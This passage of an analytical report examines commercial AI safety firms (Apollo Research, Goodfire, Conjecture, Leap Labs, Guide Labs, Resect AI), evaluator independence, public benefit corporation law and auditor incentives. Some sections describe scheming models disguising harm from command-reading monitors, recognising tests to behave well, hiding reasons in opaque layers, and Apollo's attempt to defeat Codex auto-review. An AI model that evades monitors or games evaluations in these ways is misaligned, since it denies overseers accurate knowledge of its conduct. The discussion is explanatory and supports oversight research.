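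Apollo started from failures that agents were already causing and used a method that could catch them in closed models, whereas Goodfire started with a method for reading models and looked for problems it could solve. Apollo's approach makes Watcher easier to explain to buyers, who may already have lost a database because of an agent. But it also means Apollo's first product does nothing to establish the tests of models' internals that the company wanted in 2024. A judge that reads an agent's commands can miss harm disguised as ordinary work, and a capable scheming model would presumably try to disguise it.

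Still, Watcher is more relevant to the largest risks than most of what Goodfire has sold. Blocking an agent that tries to copy a secret key is useful whether the agent is confused or scheming, and a frontier developer needs the same kind of control over agents that work on its next model. Apollo also intends to publish its monitoring research and reports on risks it finds in large deployments, so developers could learn from Watcher without buying it. But there is no known example of a frontier developer doing so.

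### The conflict between selling and assessing

Apollo continued to assess frontier models after it launched Watcher. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo now has commercial reasons to make such a report harsher and others to make it milder. An alarming report about OpenAI's models would help sell Watcher to companies that use Codex. But OpenAI could respond by giving Apollo less access or less paid work, and it is also a possible customer for Watcher. Apollo said in January that it would first offer its product to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, a group that includes the developers it assesses.

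These pressures don't cancel out, because a reader can't tell which was stronger in a particular report.

A pilot with OpenAI in September 2026 shows how close Apollo's evaluation and monitoring businesses have become. According to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, Apollo tried to defeat Codex auto-review, OpenAI's system for checking what Codex does, after a similar pilot with Anthropic. Apollo's product, Watcher, does much the same job for the same agent, so any weakness in OpenAI's system gives customers a reason to buy Watcher. Apollo found vulnerabilities and is helping OpenAI fix them, as a safety organisation should but a competitor usually wouldn't. It has since said it is moving away from this kind of testing towards embedded evaluations, because they give a fuller picture of a developer's monitoring.

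Apollo's main protection is to keep the product team separate from research. This separation can stop confidential findings from reaching the people who build Watcher, but it does less to change the incentives, since both teams work for the same chief executive and investors. Apollo also published norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025, two months before it announced the new company.

Marius Hobbhahn's own warning about "getting pulled sideways" describes the danger well. A large Watcher contract with OpenAI would disqualify Apollo from its current work there under the conditions set by the evaluators' forum that Transluce chairs. Apollo could remove much of the doubt by promising not to sell Watcher to any developer it assesses, but it would lose some of its most obvious customers.

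### Four claims to test at OpenAI

Apollo's pilot is one of four embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models ever try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them or their successors.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks earlier, Apollo had listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

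- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI's version of the second claim is easier to meet. It requires that strong tests "do not elicit subversion", but a scheming model could meet that standard by recognising the tests and behaving well. This is a realistic worry, since Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI had shown that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

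The approach resembles a financial audit, in which the company makes a statement and the auditor looks for evidence against it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says many of its principles come from auditing in other high-stakes industries. One clear counterexample refutes any of the four claims, but supporting a claim takes broad access. Suppose a training run has ten stages and Apollo can study only one. If that stage rewards the model for switching off a monitor, the first claim is false. If it doesn't, Apollo still has nine stages to examine and has learned nothing about what the model did during internal use.

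Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and say which questions it couldn't assess.

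Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo might be able to establish this from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. This gives readers some protection against mistaking missing evidence for a sign that nothing went wrong, though they may never learn what was left out.

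It isn't clear whether OpenAI pays for the pilot. Apollo was already earning money from frontier developers in 2024, so a fee would not be new, but readers of the two reports should know if there is one.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. EconoTimes reported that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that after Alex Meinke complained about "one part of one model's training", OpenAI's Mark Chen called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. The safety group Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing that the access offered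 was too limited to assess the four claims.

Chen's word "initial" may be important because OpenAI had divided the assessment into two stages and may intend to give Apollo more access later. If so, part of the argument is about timing. If the access stays as narrow as Meinke describes, Apollo could say something about the first claim but very little about the other three, and it would spend most of its reports explaining what it couldn't find out.

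The argument is also some evidence of Apollo's independence. OpenAI controls how much Apollo can see and makes one of the two agents that Watcher supports without extra work, so Apollo had good reasons to complain privately. A reputation for standing up to OpenAI might help Apollo win other customers, but complaining publicly still risked its relationship with the company whose cooperation it needs most.

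## Four smaller firms: Conjecture, Leap Labs, Guide Labs and Resect AI

Conjecture, a London startup, planned to fund safety research by selling products two years before Goodfire existed. Lee Sharkey worked there before he led Apollo's interpretability team and then joined Goodfire. Conjecture later gave up interpretability as a main line of work. Leap Labs, which started in 2023, now uses interpretability to find patterns in scientific data. Guide Labs trains language models designed to be interpretable from the start, and Resect AI, the newest of the four, aims to stop companies' models from making things up. Goodfire moved from a general tool for examining models to working on its customers' particular problems, and these four firms give some idea of whether that path is usual.

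### Conjecture's research and its products

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture on 8 April 2022. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models. Conjecture (2022) argued that a for-profit company with products could raise money quickly and still be free to expand alignment research. Eric Ho made much the same argument 20 months later.

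Interpretability was one of several items on Conjecture's research agenda. The company wanted methods that would work on models with many billions of parameters, and one of its ideas was to train a language model to label neurons, which OpenAI and then Transluce later did. Conjecture had no product yet. In the comments under the forum version, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, it said it might sell access to models, "interpretability tools or services", or something else. The founders held a supermajority of the votes and intended never to give up control, so investors couldn't force them to change course.

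Eight months later the founders were changing course. In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture conceded that most of its research had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its interpretability team had studied polytopes, which are regions of possible activations within which a network behaves like a simple linear function. The team found that polytopes mixed unrelated concepts less than single neurons do. Conjecture thought the clearest sign of progress in interpretability was being able to do something new. Nobody could do anything new with this finding, so Conjecture called the practical value of polytopes "negligible".

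Conjecture was also short of money. Senior staff had spent a lot of time courting the established donors to alignment research, and for a few months the company had shaped its research to be easy for those donors to assess, which slowed it down. Trying to please donors had distorted the research in the way that people who distrust for-profit safety work usually worry investors will. Conjecture concluded that it should have built products and approached venture capitalists sooner.

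Conjecture therefore set up a product arm, Lemma Labs, to build many demos quickly and see which ones people liked. The product team would use the company's infrastructure without taking resources from research. Its products only had to make money and didn't need any connection with safety. In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, which transcribes speech. Several companies already sold similar software, and OpenAI's Whisper did the same thing for free.

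At the end of 2022, a Conjecture team led by Sharkey published some quick experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The results on a language model were weak, but two other groups developed the method further, including one at Anthropic, whose study came out in October 2023. Sharkey later guessed that the early report had sped up Anthropic's line of research by between a few days and four months. Goodfire built its first product on SAEs, so Conjecture had helped to start the commercial interpretability business by publishing a method that it never sold. Sharkey and many of his interpretability colleagues had left Conjecture by the time Anthropic's study appeared.

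They left after Conjecture turned to what it calls cognitive emulation. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) lists interpretability among the ideas the company had tried during "many months of dead ends". Cognitive emulation breaks a task into small steps like those a person would take, then combines language models with ordinary software to make each step reliable. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 99% of the time.

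Leahy called this "the AI businesses actually want to buy" and said Conjecture was working with its first enterprise customers, whom he didn't name. He wasn't surprised that the market had been looking for a good solution for reliability. He may be right, since reliability is where the interests of businesses and safety researchers most plausibly overlap. But his earlier product had little to do with his mission, so he had a strong reason to believe in this overlap.

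By December 2024 Conjecture was selling a more ordinary product. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes Tactics, a platform that handles databases, logins and connections to language models for people who build AI applications. The company had also designed a programming language for such applications. Cognitive emulation, which Conjecture had been "all in" on ten months earlier, had become the last and most speculative phase of a five-phase plan, though Leahy and Alfour wrote that a fair amount of work on it was already done. They said they were starting with infrastructure because poor tools had held up their own researchers more often than a lack of ideas had.

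In the roadmap, they are also pessimistic about the original interpretability programme. A developer who starts from an already trained model, they write, can't know everything it has learned, and reverse engineering "seems hopeless". They would prefer to train an "empty" language model on patterns without facts, add facts one at a time, and check what the model concludes from each. This was too expensive for Conjecture to try. The company kept a little interpretability in software that examines a network's internals to help debug prompts, but was still using it only in-house.

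Some critics predicted in 2023 that commercial pressure would push Conjecture either to train stronger language models itself, joining the race to build more powerful AI, or to rent them from the companies it was worried about. Otherwise, they argued, a competitor with a stronger model could copy any successful product. Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and replied that the leading developers were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because the market demanded it. That may be true, but it leaves open what a small company should do when it needs revenue. The second prediction was closer, because Tactics lets users switch between model providers, so its success would bring business to some of them.

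Conjecture's profile on the recruitment site Built In still describes cognitive emulation as controllable, transparent and safe, and offers to "supercharge efficiency and productivity" for large companies. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction.

### From explaining models to explaining data

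Leap Labs also started with a general tool. Its chief executive, Jessica Rumbelow, had become known for research on glitch tokens, strings of text that make language models respond bizarrely. She proposed a research organisation whose commercial applications would sustain its long-term research, according to ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*, a summary of the charitable seed grant behind the firm.

The 2023 founding statement, *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, promised a "universal interpretability engine". A customer would put in a model, preferably with its training data, and get back an explanation of what the model "knows" in terms a person could understand. The engine was meant to assume as little as possible about how the model worked, so that it would still be useful on the next year's models. This was more ambitious than Ember, which needed a separate SAE for each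 model.

Rumbelow also responded to the worry that interpretability speeds up capabilities. She expected most of the resulting improvements to be specific to one model. For example, a developer might learn that its model was biased because part of its training data was too uniform, and fix that without discovering anything that would improve models in general. She thought the safety gain outweighed the remaining risk.

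Leap Labs built a tool for scientists. *The Discovery Engine* describes an automated system that trains a deep learning model on a dataset and uses interpretability to extract the patterns the model found. The system needs only hundreds of examples and, according to the firm, works hundreds of times faster than manual analysis.

Suppose an agricultural company has measurements from 400 fields. A network learns to predict the harvest from rainfall, soil acidity and fertiliser, and the interpretability software finds that the network predicts a benefit from fertiliser only where the soil isn't too acidic. The company can test that rule in a field trial and discard the network. The founding plan was for customers who wanted to know what a network had learned because they meant to keep using it, but this customer has no AI system to make safer.

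As in Goodfire's Alzheimer's project, the main technical danger is chance patterns in a small dataset. *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, from the Leap Labs blog, recommends repeating the analysis on different subsets of the data, with different models and settings, and comparing several interpretation methods. It also suggests testing the whole procedure on artificial data with a known answer. Auditing games test safety tools in much the same way, so work for scientists could still improve methods needed for safety.

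Leap Labs chose its first markets for commercial reasons. According to a profile by The AI Conference, the company would begin with agricultural biology and materials science. Agricultural biology is a large market, and its data resemble those of the drug industry, which is harder to enter. The profile mentions Bayer as an example of a company with both crop and pharmaceutical divisions, not as a customer.

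So Leap Labs did move from explaining models to scientific discovery, and it moved further than Goodfire, which continued its language model research while working for science customers. It isn't clear that Leap Labs moved because it failed to sell its original engine. The blog post gives a more positive reason, that faster science is "the real promise of AI". Dan Balsam of Goodfire says much the same, and people who believe this may not see the change as a retreat. Leap Labs still describes its mission as using interpretability to "fully, and safely, unlock the promise of AI". The only part of the safety case left in that sentence is the word "safely", which the company omits when it describes itself in a job advertisement.

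### A language model with a readable layer

Julius Adebayo of Guide Labs published *Interpretable Intelligence* on 2 December 2024, the day Conjecture published its roadmap and three weeks before Goodfire launched Ember. In the essay, which he revised in March 2026, Adebayo (2024) makes a similar complaint about interpreting finished models. He argues that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer and understand. Guide Labs wants to build models that are interpretable by design. The company says in its launch statement that developers can build interpretability and safety constraints into a model without making it perform worse.

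The idea is easiest to follow at the last step, where a language model chooses its next token. An ordinary model has an activation h and gives each possible token t a score, uₜ · h, where uₜ is a list of weights for that token. The score is exact, but h is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret. Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, first passes h through something like an SAE, according to a participant in a forum discussion of the release. The output layer then receives a weighted sum of concepts, z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ, so the score for token t becomes

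z₁(uₜ · v₁) + z₂(uₜ · v₂) + … + zₘ(uₜ · vₘ)

Each term is one concept's contribution to the score. Suppose the token is "aspirin", the concept "medicine" has a value of 3, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the score. Medicine then contributes 1.5. If "cooking" contributes another 0.1, the total is 1.6, and a user can predict that switching off the medicine concept will lower the score to 0.1.

Ember could show customers something similar, but Goodfire had added its SAE to a finished model, and the SAE left part of each activation unexplained. Guide Labs trains Steerling with the concept layer in place, so the model's predictions have to pass through that layer. Training also pushes some of the concepts to match labels that people can understand. The labels probably come from Atlas, a system for labelling huge datasets, which *Guide Labs* (Chowdhry, 2025) lists as a component of the model.

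Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 23 February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that after training on 1.35 trillion tokens, the model performs within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. The model can trace any token it writes back to the prompt, to concepts and to training data. Users can turn concepts up or down without retraining, which Guide Labs presents as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples.

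The performance figures matter because people usually assume that a readable model must be a weaker one. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026) goes further, finding that capability and interpretability improved together across two kinds of language model and a thousandfold range of computing power. If this held at the size of frontier models, developers would have much less reason to prefer opaque ones. But Steerling is far smaller than those models, and the report comes from the company that wants to sell the approach.

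The forum discussion *Steerling-8B* raises the more basic objection that training a model's internals to match labels looks like the "most forbidden technique" critics accused Goodfire of pursuing. Such training could produce a model that seems interpretable even though the named concepts don't cause its decisions.

The objection is partly wrong about the last step, because if the output layer receives only the concepts, they determine the score by simple addition. It is much stronger as a doubt about the labels. The earlier layers determine how active each concept is, and they are as opaque as in any other model. Suppose a bank uses such a model to assess mortgages, and the concept "stable employment" becomes more active for applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The explanation would attribute the decision to employment, and the arithmetic would be correct, but the applicant would have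 lost the mortgage because of their address. To catch this, the bank would have to vary the address while keeping the employment history the same. A deceptive model could hide its reasons from its developers in the earlier layers in the same way.

Guide Labs' product is also harder to sell than Goodfire's. A company can attach a probe to the model it already runs, but it has to switch to Steerling to get Steerling's explanations. Switching might suit a lender that must explain its decisions and doesn't need the most capable model. A frontier developer would want better evidence before redesigning its training. For now, the clearest commercial support for the idea comes from investors. Chowdhry reports that Guide Labs raised $9 million in a seed round led by Initialized Capital in December 2025.

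### Resect AI's accountability layer

Resect AI started with a problem customers already complain about, false statements by AI models, rather than with a general tool. SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) reported in September that the Seattle-area company had raised $25 million to build an "accountability layer" for businesses. This software catches and reduces false statements while a model is running. Pulse 2.0's *Resect AI Launches Out Of Stealth With $25 Million In Funding* adds that the money came from private equity investors. Resect planned both an open-source release and a paid suite that would let customers observe, interpret, audit and modify a model's behaviour.

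In Goodfire's hallucination experiment, probes with a similar purpose missed many false claims, which suggests the problem is hard. Resect announced its funding before releasing its technology, so the launch shows what investors think companies will pay for, but doesn't yet show how well the product works or who will buy it. GeekWire reports that Resect planned to have 50 staff by the end of 2026, more than Goodfire had when it was worth $1.25 billion.

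Resect says its purpose is factual accuracy and transparency, especially in industries that care about AI governance. This is "safety" in the weaker, commercial sense used in Goodfire's 2024 seed announcement. Resect doesn't seem to claim that its sales will reduce the risk from superintelligent AI. Its work could still do some good, since a method that reliably detects false statements might help detect lies.

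### What found buyers, and where the safety aims went

Of these four firms, only Conjecture said it had enterprise customers, and they wanted reliable automation. Leap Labs looked for buyers who wanted discoveries, and Resect is looking for buyers who want fewer errors. None of this is good evidence of demand for explanations of models on their own. Goodfire's record is similar, since Rakuten wanted a privacy filter and Prima Mente wanted a biomarker. Guide Labs is the best test of whether customers will pay for explanations, because its models offer few other advantages over better-known models of the same size.

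Goodfire is therefore fairly typical in what it has sold, but its unusually large funding let it drop its first product without giving up interpretability research. Conjecture had raised about $10 million when it decided it could fund only one main research agenda, and it soon dropped interpretability from that agenda.

Conjecture also changed its account of how products would help. In 2022 products were meant to fund safety research, so Verbalize could serve its purpose even if it was useless for safety. By 2024 the product was supposed to be the safety research. This second arrangement is harder to check, though it sounds more faithful to the mission. A company that sells transcription software to fund alignment research can see how much research the sales paid for. But if it believes that every reliable workflow it sells is a step towards controllable AI, it can build almost anything its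 customers want without noticing a conflict with its mission.

Some of Conjecture's original aims survived because people pursued them elsewhere. Sharkey continued his interpretability research at Apollo and Goodfire, and Leahy went to ControlAI. The SAE experiments probably did more for interpretability than anything Conjecture sold, but only because the company published them despite keeping its research private by default.

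## What can bind a firm to its founding purpose

Conjecture's founders kept a supermajority of the votes so that investors could never force them to change course, but the founders later chose to change course themselves. Voting control protects a company's purpose from its investors, but not from founders who change their minds or run short of money. The company's legal form, contracts and published policies, along with outside standards, are supposed to hold it to its commitments even in those cases.

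One hypothetical offer can serve as a test of every way to bind a firm to its founding purpose. Suppose a frontier developer offers Goodfire $100 million a year for five years for the exclusive right to use its interpretability methods in training. Goodfire couldn't sell those methods to anyone else or publish them. Tom McGrath has said he would endorse this kind of training on a frontier model only after someone solves the problem of training and testing with the same kind of tool, and nobody has. But the money would pay for a lot of safety research, and the developer might train its model less carefully without Goodfire's help.

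### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Most venture-funded American startups incorporate in Delaware, so the rules in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* probably apply. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the charter that creates the company. Its directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. The law doesn't rank these or set a minimum for any of them.

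Goodfire's directors would therefore have to think about the public before they accepted the $100 million, but they could still accept it. A director meets the duty by making an informed decision, without a conflict of interest, that at least some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A director could refuse the money without breaching the duty. A director could also read McGrath's warnings, decide that the research money outweighed them, and vote to accept it, even while holding shares that would rise in value.

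If Goodfire signed an exclusive deal with OpenAI, members of the public couldn't sue over it, because directors owe no legal duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company could sue, and that stake is worth about $25 million at the February valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic might be the stockholder most likely to object, if its stake is large enough, and its reasons might have more to do with competition than with safety.

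A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. A company can promise in its charter or bylaws to publish the statement or to get certification from a third party, but the law requires neither. Goodfire's board could choose to measure progress by counting research papers, and outsiders might never learn that this was the standard.

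A lot also depends on how the charter words the benefit. Founderlodge's *Goodfire*, a listing of the company's 2024 seed round, gives the company's mission as "to advance humanity's understanding of AI" by examining the inner workings of advanced models. The purpose in the charter is the one that counts legally, and it may differ from the mission statement. But if the charter uses similar words, the exclusive contract would arguably serve the purpose, since Goodfire would learn a great deal about a frontier model. A narrower purpose, such as preserving people's ability to audit AI models, would give a reluctant director a much better argument against the contract.

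### A ruling that protects directors who turn down money

In July 2026 a Delaware court issued its first written decision on what PBC directors owe stockholders when control changes hands. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student loan company that ran short of cash in early 2025 (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A committee of independent directors looked for alternatives, then accepted money from two existing lenders. The deal let the lenders raise their share of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%.

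Other stockholders sued, arguing that MPower's directors had to seek the highest price they could reasonably get, as directors of an ordinary Delaware company must when it sells control. The court disagreed, because a duty to care only about price is incompatible with a duty to balance price against other interests, and it dismissed the case.

The plaintiffs had complained only about the money, not that the committee had neglected the public benefit, so the court didn't have to decide how much neglect would be too much. The ruling makes it safer for a board to keep a promise that costs stockholders money, but it adds no risk for a board that breaks one.

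Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) would make little difference to whether a firm could turn down a $100 million contract, because the directors of an ordinary company can also refuse a customer if they think that is better for the company in the long run. The PBC form matters more once a board has decided to sell the company, because the board can then accept a lower bid from a buyer who would protect the purpose.

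Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each interest. This could have some effect on a decision like Goodfire's, since a director who cares about the mission can insist that the others put their reasons in writing. Apollo's mission director could do the same. But the minutes are private, so this depends on the board having such a director.

### What investors need, and what a buyer can change

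With a high valuation, refusing a contract costs a company much more than the lost fee. Suppose the investors in Goodfire's February round hope to make five times their money. Ignoring any new shares, the company would have to be worth $6.25 billion. If the market valued it at ten times its yearly revenue, it would need $625 million a year. The exclusive contract would supply about a sixth of that, so by refusing it the board would give up $1 billion of the company's value on paper.

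Investors who care about safety would still feel this pressure. Venture funds usually have to return money to their own backers within about ten years, so they eventually need a sale or a stock market listing. Stockholders also elect the directors, so investors with enough votes can replace a board that keeps turning down money.

A company that acquired the firm would also control its purpose. Delaware used to offer some protection against this. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, and on appraisal rights, which let dissenting stockholders have a court set a fair price for their shares. The legislature has since removed those rules. By default, the board and a majority of the voting stock can now delete the public benefit from the charter. A buyer that owned all of Goodfire would have that majority,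 choose the directors, and be the only stockholder who could sue them.

Even a buyer that was itself a PBC, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, could stop selling Goodfire's tools to rival frontier developers because it sincerely believed that its own success was good for the world. The exclusive contract would have much the same effect on the methods it covered, but stockholders and the public would be less likely to notice because Goodfire wouldn't change hands. So we can't infer from Goodfire's refusal to sell itself to OpenAI how it would respond to an offer for one valuable technique.

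### Contracts and published policies

A contract binds a firm more tightly than a mission statement because the other party can enforce it. Here, though, the other party is the developer, who would enforce the exclusivity. Goodfire could ask for the right to publish evidence that its methods make models harder to audit, or to withdraw if they do. These rights would let Goodfire act on its principles, but nobody could force it to use them.

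FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit, has a published policy of keeping the right to publish what it learns, apart from confidential information. According to *We are committed to transparency*, it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It will delay publication to prevent harm, for instance until a developer fixes a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competition. It signs confidentiality agreements, which often stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but won't sign anything that could stop it from commenting freely on models the public can use.

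FAR.AI caps revenue from developers at 10% of its total, which is even stricter in practice. An organisation with $20 million from other sources could accept only about $2.2 million from developers. Under such a cap, Goodfire would need $900 million a year from everyone else to take the $100 million contract.

Evaluators disagree about which money to refuse. METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, while Transluce got more than a third of its 2025 revenue from such donations. Transluce is working at OpenAI for free, while FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where it can, because it doesn't want to subsidise them. FAR.AI has a point, because when a nonprofit examines a rich company for free, its donors pay for work the company could easily afford.

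An organisation can rewrite any policy it publishes, though the change would at least be visible if the old version was specific. A 10% cap is easy to check, whereas people could argue about whether Goodfire has broken McGrath's promise not to work on "self-improving superintelligence".

### What AEF-1 requires

An outside standard is harder for one firm to rewrite. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its minimum conditions for independent evaluations, in December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce, METR and the research organisation RAND among the forum's founding members, and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

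*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions on access, resources, autonomy and methods. Transluce cites a requirement for a conflict-of-interest policy, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule on shareholdings. The last column of the table shows how each condition would apply if Goodfire took the exclusive contract and also claimed to evaluate the resulting model.

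| Subject | What AEF-1 asks for | Goodfire under the exclusive contract |
|---|---|---|
| Access | At least open-ended queries, ideally the model's internals | Met, since the training work needs the internals |
| Computing | Enough for repeated and exploratory tests | Probably met |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | Depends on the release date |
| Autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, methods and presentation of results | Doubtful if the developer directs the work |
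| Methods | The evaluator is open about them | Not met, since the methods are secret |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator publishes and applies a policy | Possible, but the fee would remain |
| Shares in the developer | People who own them, or whose immediate family does, step aside | Met if those people step aside, but the fee isn't a shareholding |
| Ownership by a competitor | The evaluator discloses it | Goodfire would disclose Anthropic's stake |

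The contract alone wouldn't violate AEF-1, because the standard covers independent evaluations and supplying a training method isn't one. But under the limit on other business in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, Goodfire would have to choose between supplying the method and evaluating the model.

Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the forum's members aren't independent enough, because the same people and the same effective altruism money appear repeatedly across its twelve member organisations, and some of the people came from AI companies. People involved in the forum then pointed him to AEF-1. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the standard misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. It also lets a competitor control an evaluator if the evaluator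 discloses the ownership, and lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret.

He illustrates this with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Transluce's own policy, which it designed to be consistent with AEF-1, doesn't mention siblings.

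The forum could close most of these gaps by asking for more disclosure and a waiting period before evaluators take jobs at companies they have assessed. Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". Apollo's public complaint about its access to OpenAI is hard to explain if developers already control their evaluators. His best objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. The standard applies to one evaluation at a time, and the developer still decides who does the next one.

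### Who pays the examiner in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, ordered the more polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

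*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants, most of them in textiles, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. Other experts repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within days. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $960) in the first year, and in the second it ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

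Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported 73% of airborne particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When the experts measured again, only 19% were in that range. Under the new system, false readings were much less common but didn't disappear. The auditors reported 39% of readings in that range, and the experts found 14%.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. By the end, their particle levels averaged under 200 parts per million, compared with over 250 in the old system and a limit of 150. One measure of water pollution was half as high as in the old system. In a separate test, the researchers more than doubled the number of government inspections, and preliminary results showed no significant reduction in pollution.

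Competition had made the old audits worse. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses and gone into consulting because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The researchers also changed who chose the auditor, raised the fee, added repeat visits and, in the second year, rewarded accuracy. A developer or a government that copied only one of these changes might get a much smaller benefit.

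### How far this applies to AI

Selling tools is different from auditing. Rakuten bought its privacy filter to use it, and would gain nothing from a filter that falsely reported success. A polluting plant bought an audit report for the regulator to read, and a false report could save it money. An embedded assessor is much closer to an auditor, because the public and the developer's board rely on its report, and the developer may prefer a mild one.

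The arrangement that failed in Gujarat let plants choose and pay their own auditors, and the experiment removed their control over both. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI was unpaid, but OpenAI still chose its assessor.

Other differences weaken the comparison. An expert can repeat a pollution reading a few days later with an agreed method, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model is deceptive. The plants also had a reason to respond to accurate reports, because the regulator sometimes imposed costly penalties, while a critical report on an AI model may only embarrass its developer. Duflo and colleagues also thought their reform would be less useful for the largest plants, whose auditors were mostly big nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect. METR and Transluce are arguably more like those institutions than like the small firms in the study.

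Even so, several people have proposed something similar for AI. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay into a fund. Its administrator, independent of both developers and evaluators, would choose and pay the evaluators. They cite the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their business to a more generous agency, and the agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Who should choose and pay auditors may soon be a practical question in Illinois, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

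Kalkar and colleagues also argue that evaluators shouldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Under their proposal, Goodfire could sell a company the training method or certify that the trained model was still safe to audit, but not both.

### The case for relying on customers

All these devices rest on the assumption that revenue is the danger, but revenue can also give a company a reason to build tools that work. Rakuten could stop paying for a filter that let addresses through, while a donor may go on funding a tool that nobody uses. Donors can also distort research, as Conjecture found. Binding a company to its founding purpose may also hold it to a plan that was wrong, as Goodfire's early reliance on SAEs arguably was.

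Gujarat's auditors also had customers, and those customers punished them for honest reports. Customers push a company to report truthfully when a false result would hurt them, but discourage it from doing so when the harm would fall on somebody else.

The $100 million contract would involve both kinds of pressure. The developer has an interest in not being deceived by its own model, but it would notice a drop in coding ability much sooner than it would notice that the model had become harder to audit.

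Goodfire could use the contract to tie its income more closely to its founding purpose. Suppose the developer paid $60 million a year outright and another $40 million only if auditors found deliberately planted flaws as often after training with Goodfire's method as before. An independent fund would choose the auditors and pay them the same amount whatever they found, and the auditors would use tools that Goodfire and the developer had kept out of training. Goodfire would then lose money if its method made models harder to audit. No law requires such a clause, so the developer would have to agree to it, and Goodfire would have to risk losing the contract by asking for it.
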